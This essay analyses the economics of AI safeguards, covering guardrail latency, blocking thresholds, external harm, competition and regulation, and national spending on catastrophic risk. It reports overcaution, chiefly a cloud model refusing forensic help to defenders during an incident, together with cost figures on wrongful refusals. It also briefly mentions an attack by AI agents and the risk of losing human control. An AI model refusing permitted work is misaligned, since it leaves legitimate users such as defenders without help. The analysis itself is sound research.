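A safeguard avoids much of this delay if it does its slow work only occasionally. *CORA* (2026) puts a small first check on an agent that operates a phone, and calls a slower model only when that check rejects an action. The average step grew from 20.5 to 21.4 seconds, although steps that needed the slower model took 34. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a language model to turn an agent's written instructions into rules, then checks actions against them in under a second. The whole process takes about 4 seconds, which is minor for a coding task that runs for several minutes. A deployer can also store and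 reuse the rules.

Fernhill can also reserve slow checks for actions that are hard to undo. If only 3 of the 50 steps send money or delete files, reviewing just those 3 at 5.1 seconds each adds about 15 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for reviewing all 50. OpenAI's developer guidance similarly suggests pausing for human approval before an agent makes cancellations, edits files or runs commands.

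### Meeting a strict time limit

Before publishing content, Airbnb checks it for violations of its rules on prices and payments, using a classifier that must return a score within 200 milliseconds. Gibson and Elmalaha's *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* describes Airbnb's own comparison of models for this job on 10,000 examples.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were accurate but typically took about 900 milliseconds per check. Airbnb trained a model with 2 billion effective parameters on hundreds of thousands of its own examples. This raised the model's F1 score from 0.563 to 0.902, about as good as the best large models. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. The trained model typically took 35 milliseconds, and 99 percent of its checks finished within about 85 milliseconds.

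The small model also returns a score, so Airbnb can choose how suspicious content must be before blocking it. GPT-6.1 Sol returned only a verdict, and 18 percent of the content it flagged was legitimate. Changing how readily it flags content would mean rewriting its instructions and testing them again.

These results are for one narrow task with plenty of training data. Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a large model for rules that change every week, and find that it is also cheaper below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute. Fernhill averages about 1,900 a minute, which is enough to justify a trained classifier.

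DoorDash, a food delivery company, used to check messages with language models alone, which was expensive. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes the replacement, in which fast internal models clear the obvious cases and a language model scores the rest. DoorDash says the new system reduced both safety incidents and latency while handling millions of messages a day.

Companies that sell safeguards run many of the published comparisons. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) reports a test in which the software company Red Hat compared its own safeguards with Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of writing out a verdict. Red Hat has an interest in the result. Airbnb also tested Jev and found it the most accurate ready-made model that answered in under 100 milliseconds.

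*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares many classifiers. Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers, but says it did the analysis independently. It ran most of the models on fast chips, with one request at a time and no network delay, so a deployer with busy servers should expect longer waits. The slowest 1 percent of checks deserve particular attention, because an agent that takes 50 steps, with one check per step, has about a 40 percent chance of meeting at least one of them.

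A tight latency limit therefore favours fixed rules, probes and small trained classifiers, especially when they can run alongside the model. It rules out language models that reason at length, repeated revisions and human approval for ordinary requests. Fernhill can still use these slower checks afterwards, as long as it can reverse the harm or stop it from spreading, but for a large payment it is better to let the user wait while they run.

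### When to block a request

The right threshold for blocking depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful request through, and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Allowing the request has an expected cost of p × H. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 – p) × R. Refusal is cheaper when

p × H > (1 – p) × R

which rearranges to

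p > R / (R + H)

If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the company should block any request with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful. Artificial Analysis makes the same point without numbers when it advises accepting more false alarms in medical tools and child safety than in consumer chat.

Harmful requests are so rare that most of the requests even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of Fernhill's billion yearly requests is harmful, and a classifier detects 95 percent of these while wrongly flagging 0.05 percent of harmless requests. It blocks 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful requests and about 500,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the blocked requests are harmful.

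Blocking harmful requests can still be worthwhile. Fernhill expects to lose $400,000 a year from harmful answers and misuse, an average of $40 per harmful request. If each block prevents the average loss, the classifier saves $380,000.

| Cost of a wrongful refusal | Threshold for blocking | Yearly cost of wrongful refusals | Loss prevented minus that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.25% | $50,000 | $330,000 |
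| $1 | 2.4% | $500,000 | –$120,000 |

If a wrongful refusal costs 10 cents, Fernhill should accept being wrong about 98 percent of the requests it blocks. If it costs $1, Fernhill should not, because the average flagged request has only a 1.9 percent chance of being harmful, below the threshold for blocking. It could then raise the score at which it blocks and refuse only the most suspicious requests. The $40 estimate is also too high if many attackers reword a blocked request and succeed on the next attempt. If half of them do, blocking a harmful request prevents only $20 of harm on average, and both thresholds roughly double.

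Published tests can hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of harmful requests than real traffic does. About 7 percent of the requests in ToxicChat, one of the data sets that Artificial Analysis used, are toxic. On such a set, more than 99 percent of the requests that Fernhill's classifier flagged would be harmful. A request with a given score can be almost certainly harmful in the test but probably harmless in use, so Fernhill has to adjust scores to its own traffic before applying the rule.

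Wrongful refusals also accumulate over an agent's steps. If a check wrongly stops 0.5 percent of harmless steps, it interrupts 22 percent of harmless 50-step tasks. At 0.05 percent, it interrupts 2.5 percent of them.

Better training can reduce both kinds of mistake. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on pairs of cases that share the same history but differ in whether the agent's next action is safe. They added harmless uses of the same tools so that the classifier could not treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. During training, they gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the classifier judged less accurately. On two benchmarks, the classifier reduced attackers' success by 77 percent and lowered the agent's task score by only 2.8 points.

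### The complaint from security defenders

Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that strict models hurt the people who protect computer systems. Bianco gives the example of Hugging Face, whose usual cloud model refused to help with forensic work while the company was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. Switching to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights and fewer restrictions, delayed its response. Most organisations do not have the skills to switch models in the middle of an attack, while attackers can choose a model that does not refuse.

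This argument affects both costs in the blocking rule. A refusal during an attack may cost a defender hundreds of dollars instead of cents, which raises R. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a refusal prevents less harm, which lowers H. Both changes raise the threshold, so the company should block less.

But H can also be very large in cybersecurity. If a refusal costs a defender $500 and a working attack would do $50,000 of damage, the threshold is still only 1 percent. The argument about attackers is also weaker where the restricted model is much more capable than the free ones, though Bianco says models with downloadable weights have closed most of the gap in reasoning. One incident does not show how often refusals slow defenders down. Bianco advises security teams to keep a fallback model ready and to record how often their models refuse, and those records would provide some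 of the missing evidence.

### Alternatives to refusal

A company can reduce the harm from a safeguard's mistakes by responding less drastically. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists two alternatives to blocking: masking personal details while letting the rest through, and recording the problem without intervening. OpenAI's software can reject a single tool call and explain why, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

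Asking the user is another option, and it changes the blocking rule. Suppose Fernhill's agent is about to make a payment. A fraudulent payment would cost $1,000, and wrongly refusing a genuine one would cost $20, so with only two choices Fernhill should refuse above a 2 percent chance of fraud. Now suppose that asking for confirmation costs 50 cents of the user's time and stops 90 percent of fraudulent payments. The cheapest response becomes:

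| Chance that the payment is fraudulent | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.06% | Pay |
| 0.06% to 16% | Ask the user |
| Above 16% | Refuse |

Between 2 and 16 percent, Fernhill now asks a question instead of refusing. Between 0.06 and 2 percent, it checks payments that it would otherwise have made without asking.

Asking the user to confirm a payment works when someone has hijacked the agent, because the user does not want the payment and can refuse it. It is useless when the user is the attacker, who will confirm. People who are asked too often may also stop reading the questions, and asking would then stop far fewer than 90 percent of frauds.

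For users who might be attackers, the company can instead check who they are in advance and relax the filters for those it trusts, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. If only 1 in 10 million requests from verified security teams is harmful, a request that Fernhill's classifier flags has about a 0.02 percent chance of being harmful, far below even the 0.25 percent threshold, so blocking it would be a mistake. However, anyone who steals a verified account gets the relaxed filters too, and a team that applies for access during an attack may get it too late.

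Fernhill can also escalate flagged requests, as a cascade does, instead of refusing them. Having people review all of its roughly 510,000 flagged requests at three minutes each would take about 25,000 hours a year, or 15 full-time staff, who would probably cost more than the $380,000 the classifier saves. A second automatic check that still flags 95 percent of the harmful requests and clears 99 percent of the harmless ones would leave about 14,000 for people to review, 64 percent of them harmful. Reviewing those would take about 700 hours, less than half of one person's working year. The second check can take several seconds, since only one request in 2,000 has to wait for it. A chat user will not wait for a human reviewer, so Fernhill would have to refuse the remaining requests provisionally and restore access when a reviewer finds a mistake.

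## When harm falls on other people

A company that minimises its own costs spends on safeguards until the last dollar prevents one dollar of its own losses. An incident at Fernhill costs other people four times as much as it costs the company, but the $347,000 budget that is best for Fernhill doesn't account for that harm.

### Fernhill's budget when everyone counts

To find the social optimum, we use the same formula but replace Fernhill's own $2 million with the total expected harm, $10 million a year. This raises αvL from 20 to 100, so the best budget is (√100 – 1) / 0.00001, or $900,000.

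| Spending | Chance of an incident | Fernhill's expected loss | Expected harm to others | Fernhill's total cost | Everyone's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $2,000,000 | $8,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| $347,000 | 8.9% | $447,000 | $1,789,000 | $794,000 | $2,583,000 |
| $900,000 | 4% | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,900,000 |
| $2,000,000 | 1.9% | $95,000 | $381,000 | $2,095,000 | $2,476,000 |

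Fernhill saves $306,000 a year by stopping at $347,000, but this leaves other people with $989,000 more expected harm. Society is $683,000 a year worse off.

Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, extended the original model in the same way, by adding external harm to the company's own loss. They conclude that the best budget rises by at most 37 percent of the expected external harm. For Fernhill, that limit is $2.94 million, which raises its budget ceiling from $736,000 to $3.68 million. Its best budget actually rises by far less, $553,000.

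This bound is safer to use as a limit on total spending than on the increase in spending. Suppose Fernhill's risk followed an exponential curve on which the first dollar spent prevented exactly one dollar of Fernhill's own loss. Its private optimum would be zero and the social optimum would be $3.22 million. The increase would then exceed $2.94 million, although the total would still be below $3.68 million.

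The harm from stopping early depends heavily on the price of safeguards.

| Cost of halving the risk | Private optimum | Social optimum | Yearly cost to society of stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $131,000 | $306,000 | $216,000 |
| $100,000 | $347,000 | $900,000 | $683,000 |
| $1 million | $414,000 | $2,162,000 | $2,161,000 |
| $2 million | $0 | $2,472,000 | $3,056,000 |

Out of self-interest, Fernhill buys most of the useful protection when safeguards are cheap, but little or none when they are expensive, even though other people would gain far more than the safeguards cost. Engineers who make a classifier cheaper to run therefore also reduce the harm from underinvestment, even if the company's incentives stay the same.

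External harm also affects when to block a request. With wrongful refusals at $1 each, Fernhill lost $120,000 a year on its classifier, because a harmful request cost the company only $40 on average. If each harmful request also did $160 of harm to other people, the classifier would prevent $1.9 million of total harm a year at a cost of $500,000 in wrongful refusals. Refusals can also hurt outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital whose security staff cannot get help during an attack, so a full calculation would count that harm as a cost of blocking.

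Gordon, Loeb and their colleagues interviewed senior executives about their security budgets. They report that the executives mostly described risk as an expected loss to the firm and gave little, if any, weight to externalities.

### Free riding and weakest links

Companies can spend too little even when no outsider is at risk. Suppose five companies build products on the same model, and each expects to lose $2 million a year because of a weakness in it. Any of them can pay for improvements that protect all five. If improvements reduce the risk along Fernhill's curve, the group does best by spending $900,000 in total. But each company compares the cost only with its own loss, so none wants to spend more once the total reaches $347,000.

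In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian calls this the total-effort case, because protection depends on the sum of what everyone spends. If some companies gain more per dollar than others, the one that gains the most pays for everything and the others free ride, benefiting without paying. That company may not be the one that can do the work most cheaply. For example, a deployer with a lot to lose might pay for a filter that the developer could have built for half the price.

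The problem grows with the number of companies. With twenty instead of five, the best total rises to $1.9 million, but self-interest still leads to only $347,000.

The order in which companies act can make this worse. If the first company knows that another will step in, it may spend nothing, even if it has more to gain per dollar. The second company then pays for the lower level of protection that suits it. Varian therefore recommends that the company with less to gain per dollar go first. A developer has to act before the deployers who use its model. This order works well if the deployers have more to gain per dollar, but if the developer does, it may leave the work to them.

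In the weakest-link case, protection depends on whoever spends least. A fraudster who can use any of ten similar assistants needs only the one with the worst filter, so better filters on the other nine may stop nobody. Varian finds that identical companies can reach the best level for the group without outside pressure, because each gains by matching the others but not by exceeding them. When companies differ, the one with the least to gain per dollar sets the level for everyone. Larger groups then tend to be less safe, since they are more likely to include a careless member. Even the best level for the group may be too low for society, because Varian's analysis includes only the members' own losses.

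### When one company's protection depends on its partners

An intruder who breaks into one company can often use its access to reach others. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) analyse this kind of risk in *Interdependent Security*, starting with airlines. They find that identical companies have two stable outcomes across a wide range of costs and risks: either all of them invest in protection or none do.

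Suppose Fernhill and five partners let their agents exchange files. Each company has a 10 percent chance of a direct attack that would cost it $5 million. For $300,000 a year, a company can protect itself completely against direct attacks, but not against intrusions that arrive from a partner. Each unprotected partner has a 20 percent chance of passing on an intrusion, which would also cost the company that receives it $5 million.

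If all five partners have protection, Fernhill's own protection is worth $500,000 a year, so Fernhill should buy it. With two unprotected partners, the chance that neither passes on an intrusion is 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8). Fernhill's protection makes a difference only in that case, so its value drops to $320,000. With three unprotected partners it is worth $256,000, which is less than it costs, and with five it is worth only $164,000. Kunreuther and Heal show that the incentive to buy protection can approach zero as the number of unprotected companies grows.

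If all six companies buy protection, each pays $300,000 and avoids the losses. If none does, each has about a 70 percent chance of losing $5 million. No company can avoid that outcome by acting alone, but if three agreed to buy protection, a fourth would have only two unprotected partners and would gain by buying it too. The last two would then follow. With a shared filter, by contrast, each company has less reason to pay when others already do, so the same agreement would reduce what the rest contribute.

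### When customers cannot see the protection

A company may also neglect its own paying customers, whose losses do not count as external harm here. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models firms that spend on security to protect themselves and their clients, who cannot observe how much the firms spend. Firms in the model may try to signal their spending to attract clients, but they still invest too little.

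Suppose a $300,000 safeguard would save Fernhill's customers $500,000 a year. Fernhill would buy it if customers could check that it works, because they would pay higher prices for it. If they cannot check, a competitor can make the same promise, skip the safeguard and charge less. Customers do notice the delays and wrongful refusals that safeguards can cause, so a company that cuts a safeguard may look better to them. Bengio and colleagues note that developers seldom disclose everything they know about their models, including internal test results.

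In the Bank of Canada model, a regulator can correct the underinvestment by setting a minimum level of spending or by making firms bear losses that would otherwise fall on their clients. Either remedy leads firms to invest the best possible amount, given what clients cannot see.

### Races

Competition over release dates can make a company skip safeguards that would pay for themselves. Suppose Fernhill and a rival each earn $10 million a year from similar assistants, and each is about to release a new version. Delaying the release to finish its safeguards would cost each company $1 million, but the safeguards would remove an expected loss of $2 million, so without competition both would wait. But if only one waits, the other takes $4 million of its sales.

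| Fernhill's yearly profit | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill waits | $9 million | $5 million |
| Fernhill releases early | $12 million | $8 million |

Releasing early is more profitable for Fernhill whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. So they both release early and earn $8 million instead of the $9 million they would earn if both waited. Both would gain from an enforceable agreement to wait, and so would anyone the finished safeguards would protect.

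The result depends on how much an early release adds to sales. In this example, both companies would wait if releasing early added less than $1 million, the net benefit of the safeguards. An incident can also lose a company its lead, since an outage as long as Claude Fable 5's gives customers time to move to competitors.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure between countries, which may hesitate to slow their own developers if they think other countries will not slow theirs. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, so competition has not removed every precaution, but there is little evidence on how well developers keep such commitments over time.

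### When protection moves the harm elsewhere

Safeguards can also shift harm onto other people. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may break into the house next door. The alarm then protects its owner without making the street safer, and residents may buy more alarms than they would if they decided together.

*Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security* (Shim, 2010) applies this idea to computer attacks. Protection against untargeted attacks, such as viruses, also helps other firms because it slows the spread, so firms buy too little of it. Firms buy too much protection against targeted attacks, such as hacking, because it can divert attackers to someone else.

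In surveys of Korean firms from 2007 and 2008, those that had faced targeted attacks invested less than those that had faced untargeted ones, as one of Shim's hypotheses predicted. This support is limited because the surveys did not measure the harm to other firms, so the comparison does not show that either group spent more than was best for everyone.

Fernhill's socially optimal spending depends heavily on the share of blocked attackers who succeed elsewhere. Suppose all its incidents come from attackers, and an attack that moves to a rival does as much damage to the rival and the public as it would have done to Fernhill and the public. If half of the blocked attackers move, Fernhill's safeguards prevent only half as much harm, and the social optimum falls from $900,000 to $607,000. At 80 percent, the social optimum equals the private optimum of $347,000, and at higher shares Fernhill spends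 more than is socially optimal.

The share of prevented harm that moves to another company probably varies a great deal between threats. A fraudster who wants help writing convincing emails can use almost any assistant, but someone who wants the records of Fernhill's customers has to get them from Fernhill or its suppliers. When an agent deletes files by mistake, there is no attacker to go elsewhere, so preventing the mistake does not move the harm to another company. The argument that developers overspend is therefore strongest for routine misuse that many models can support, and much weaker for abilities that only one or two models have.

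### One provider and many competing firms

Most of these models treat companies as equals, but AI deployers often depend on a single developer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider that rents its language model to several competing firms. The firms could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

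The provider first decides how much to invest in safety training. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and competes for customers. In the main version, accidents cost only the firms, through fines and lost reputation. A firm's cost per unit of output is

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses, and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data helps less with a firm's task than the firm's own data does. The second term is the part of the accident cost that more data can reduce, and it has the same shape as Gordon and Loeb's power curve.

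Each firm has a target level of safety, at which another dollar of training would save it only one dollar. If the provider's model falls short of that target, the firm makes up the difference. A firm with a target of 100 units of useful data adds 40 if the provider supplies 60, and nothing if the provider supplies 120. With enough firms in the market, the provider may supply all the data, because one improvement to the model benefits every firm.

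The provider invests even though accidents cost it nothing, because firms pay more for a safer model. The fee splits the gain from using the model according to each side's bargaining power. Suppose the provider could spend $600,000 on training that would save twenty agencies $50,000 each on their own training, a total of $1 million. If the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, it collects only $500,000 of that, so it does not invest. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for the training, but each negotiates separately.

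Tsoy finds that the provider invests more in safety when it sells subscriptions than when it charges for each token. A charge per token raises the cost of every sale, so the firms using its model sell less and the provider can collect less of the gain. Adding more providers lowers the fees but doesn't change the level of safety. If the firms instead use a free model with downloadable weights, safety is generally lower, because no provider earns fees by improving it for everyone.

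Competition among the firms has the opposite effect. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole, so each firm invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Tsoy's formulas give the following results for five firms with β = 1, as long as the firms still add some training of their own. Market welfare is industry profit plus the benefit to consumers from buying the products. The last column also includes harm to other people, set at four times the firms' reducible accident costs, the same ratio as at Fernhill.

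| Similarity of products (0 to 1) | Safety compared with the best level for industry profit | Compared with the best level for market welfare | Compared with the best level after adding harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% above | 13% below | 56% below |
| 0.5 | 53% above | 3% below | 53% below |
| 0.8 | 91% above | 9% above | 48% below |

When products are very similar, competition pushes safety above the best level for both profit and market welfare. But once we count harm to other people, safety falls short, and competition closes little of the gap. The finding that firms invest "too much" therefore holds only when this harm is left out.

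Tsoy's main welfare measure also omits the direct harm accidents do to consumers, which an appendix adds. Counting this harm does not always raise the best level of investment. Fewer accidents make production cheaper, so firms sell more. If some harm remains however much firms invest, the extra sales can increase the total harm. The last column of the table assumes that enough investment could remove all the added harm.

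The model covers frequent, smaller errors, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. It assumes identical firms that gain only a modest cost advantage from AI, so it applies poorly to markets in which access to a new AI model could drive competitors out of business.

### Audits, fines and subsidies

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment. A standard for the firms' products changes nothing if it is below the level they already target. If it is higher, the firms add more training and the provider invests at least as much as before. A very strict standard can make AI unprofitable, in which case firms stop using it or the provider leaves the market.

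An audit that requires the provider to invest more may at first save money without making products safer. If the provider raises its contribution from 60 to 80 units, a firm with a target of 100 adds 20 instead of 40. The total is still 100, but the provider does the extra work once instead of every firm repeating it. Products become safer only when the provider's contribution exceeds the firms' target.

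Who should receive a subsidy also depends on whether the firms add their own training. If they do, a subsidy to them raises total safety, while a modest subsidy to the provider mostly replaces the firms' spending. If the firms add nothing, the subsidy has to go to the provider. A government could pay for it partly by taxing the provider and the firms, which would in effect make the firms share the cost of improvements they all want.

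Fines raise investment by making accidents more expensive, but they also lower profits and may slow adoption. Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider has no effect on safety in this model, because the provider raises its fees to cover it. These results assume perfect enforcement.

### How a weak rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about minimum standards. In its model, a developer brings a system to some level of safety, and a specialist improves it further for a particular use. Each pays for its own contribution, and in the simplest example the cost is the square of the improvement. The two companies share revenue equal to the final level of safety.

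With an equal split of the revenue, the results are:

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, a developer that cuts its contribution gets a less safe product and less revenue. If a rule sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, the developer can contribute nothing and leave all the safety work to the specialist. Both companies had exceeded that minimum voluntarily, and the rule makes the product slightly less safe.

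The loss can be larger. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and one just above 0.375 lowers safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that unless one company takes all the revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

Rules that apply to both companies can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits. Each company pays the full cost of its improvements but gets only half of the revenue from them, so both improve the product too little. Both would gain from promising to do more, but the specialist acts last and would have a reason to break the promise. A rule makes the promise credible, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

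Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' model having simpler costs and not directly modelling competition and bargaining. Much of the disagreement comes from how the specialists behave. In the table, a specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, unless a rule forces it to add more. In Tsoy's model, firms already make up for any shortfall below their target, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back. To find out which model applies, a regulator could check whether deployers add more safeguards when the AI system they build on has weaker ones. If they do not, regulating deployers alone is risky.

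A rule can also backfire inside a single company. Gordon and colleagues show that if a firm has a fixed security budget and already spends it well, pressure to divide the money differently makes the firm less secure.

### How far markets can go

The best case for relying on markets starts with business customers, who buy repeatedly, can test a product before signing a contract, and lose money when it fails. Tsoy's model shows that they can give a provider a reason to invest in safety even if accidents cost the provider nothing directly. A developer with a reputation for careless work could lose years of sales, which may be worth far more than any single fine.

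Reputation can achieve most of this even if it works imperfectly. Suppose Fernhill loses one dollar of future sales for every four dollars of harm it does to other people. Its expected loss rises from $2 million to $4 million, and its private optimum rises from $347,000 to $532,000. That is still well below $900,000, but the yearly cost to society of stopping early falls from $683,000 to about $213,000.

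Reputation is probably not usually this strong. Gordon and colleagues studied major breaches at the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus, the security company RSA and the bank JPMorgan Chase. They found that breaches like these often cut earnings for the year, but usually had no significant effect on long-term financial results, such as the share price. Senior executives often lost their jobs, which may worry managers more than a temporary fall in profit. The companies also increased security spending immediately after a breach. This could partly explain why their finances recovered, but it came too late for people whose data the attackers already had. These four cases cannot show how many other companies invested early because they feared similar consequences.

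Markets work best when the harm falls quickly and visibly on a paying customer. If Fernhill's agent deletes a company's files, the company will know which product did it, demand compensation and perhaps move to a competitor. Markets work less well after a leak of customer records. The business that shared the records can switch to a competitor, but the people described in them may never have heard of Fernhill.

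Customers put the least pressure on developers when the harm is spread over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. Bengio and colleagues give the example of intimate images made without the subject's consent. The person pictured is harmed, but the user who made the image got what they wanted. Fraud victims are also harmed by someone else's use of a model, and they usually can't find out which model wrote the message. The only customer involved is the fraudster, who has no reason to complain about weak safeguards.

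## Spending against catastrophic risks

In Fernhill's ordinary incidents, other people lose four times as much as the company does. In a catastrophe the ratio can be hundreds to one, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose Fernhill is worth $50 million, and its model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster that does $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Fernhill would go bankrupt after paying $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year, and under the Gordon–Loeb ceiling it would spend less than $19,000 on prevention. If the disaster did $20 billion in damage instead, the expected harm would double, but Fernhill's budget would stay the same.

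Counting everyone's losses would correct this if people agreed on the probability, but they disagree widely. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers about the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Jones's own baseline is 1 percent. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses 75 percent in a worked example. If Fernhill's staff cannot agree whether their 0.1 percent estimate should be 0.01 or 1 percent, the expected harm could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million a year. A company can revise its estimate of ordinary incidents after each one, but it may not get the chance to do so after a catastrophe.

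Most of the victims would also be people who had never dealt with the company, and if they die, no payment can compensate them.

### How much a society should pay

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much people should give up now to reduce a one-time risk that AI kills everyone within about a decade. His model takes the development of AI as given. Each person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk, and in the main version cares only about their own remaining life, not future generations.

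The best amount follows from the same last-dollar reasoning as Fernhill's budget. Suppose a person spends 1 percent more on reducing the risk. The benefit is the resulting fall in the risk, multiplied by the value of the person's life. At the best budget this benefit equals the extra cost, which gives

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × (value of life ÷ yearly consumption)

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. For a cautious estimate, Jones sets it at 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending lowers a risk of 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, or roughly 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. The result is

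0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

That is about $1,000 a year for the average American. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States, faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, gave up about 4 percent of GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year). The comparison makes the figure look less extravagant, but as Jones acknowledges, there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount.

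The short formula treats the effectiveness of spending as fixed, although it depends on how much people have already spent. Jones's full model therefore uses an exponential curve like Gordon and Loeb's, with a minimum risk that no amount of money can remove. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and Jones's slides from August 2025 give the assumption that spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Even so, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, because the value of everyone's remaining life is so large.

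The answer depends heavily on effectiveness. The following results come from solving Jones's equation with the other baseline values unchanged.

| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | Best yearly spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing | 1.00% |
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP | 0.93% |
| 50% (baseline) | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 90% | 10.5% of GDP | 0.54% |
| 99% | 6.9% of GDP | 0.52% |

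As with Fernhill's safeguards, the best budget is largest when protection is moderately effective. It drops to zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk, or if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from 0 to 2 percent and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was best in 65 percent of the simulations, spending nothing was best in 33 percent, and spending an amount in between was best in fewer than 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, and a critic who thinks that money can hardly reduce the risk would choose different ones. Drawing the risk from 0 to 10 percent instead raises the average to 20.7 percent of GDP.

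This is a good argument against dismissing large spending by a society as absurd. In his slides, Jones calls spending about $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, straightforward to justify. The argument doesn't require anyone to value future generations or think that disaster is likely. But it requires that spending can lower the risk, and the model doesn't specify what to buy.

A single developer such as Fernhill cannot apply the 1.8 percent to its own $10 million of income and conclude that it should spend $180,000, because the formula weighs everyone's lives against everyone's spending. Fernhill's spending should depend on how much its own safeguards would change the risk. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a safeguard that lowered the chance of their extinction by one in a billion would be worth $3.4 million to them. That is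 more than Fernhill expects to lose from all its ordinary incidents, but no test can detect so small a change, and Fernhill would receive none of the $3.4 million. Jones notes that developers' decisions have huge effects on others and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

### Taking computing from customers or from research

Developers of the most advanced models cannot make them safer just by spending more money, because they are short of computing power. They use it to serve customers, develop more capable models and do safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks which of the first two uses should be reduced to allow more safety research.

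The model covers an 18-month period of rapid progress, from an AI that can do all of a developer's programming to one that outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. At first, 50 percent of computing goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Each month that a capable AI is in use and each step to a stronger one carry some risk of a permanent loss of human control. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk by the same proportion.

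Taking computing power from customers deprives them of the answers it would have produced, but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research delays every later model, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one but also leaves the world exposed for longer to the models already in use. Customers lose in this case too, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed from capability research when the period ends.

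Gan compares the two sources by how much they reduce cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks, for each unit of service that customers lose:

| Source of the extra safety computing | Hazard removed per unit of lost service |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use its chips as soon as the period ends | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers cannot use them | 0.111 |

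In the first case, delay is expensive, so taking computing from customers costs less than taking it from capability research. In the second, delay costs customers little, and capability research is the cheaper source. The cheaper source changes when customers would end up with 63.5 percent of all computing.

Other assumptions can reverse this conclusion. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of computing, taking a little away delays it so little that it is the better source either way. Anthropic may be in this position. Gan calculates from the company's filing to go public that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026. However, the other 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could be below 64 percent. Capability research is also the better source if customers already have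 so little computing that losing more would hurt them badly.

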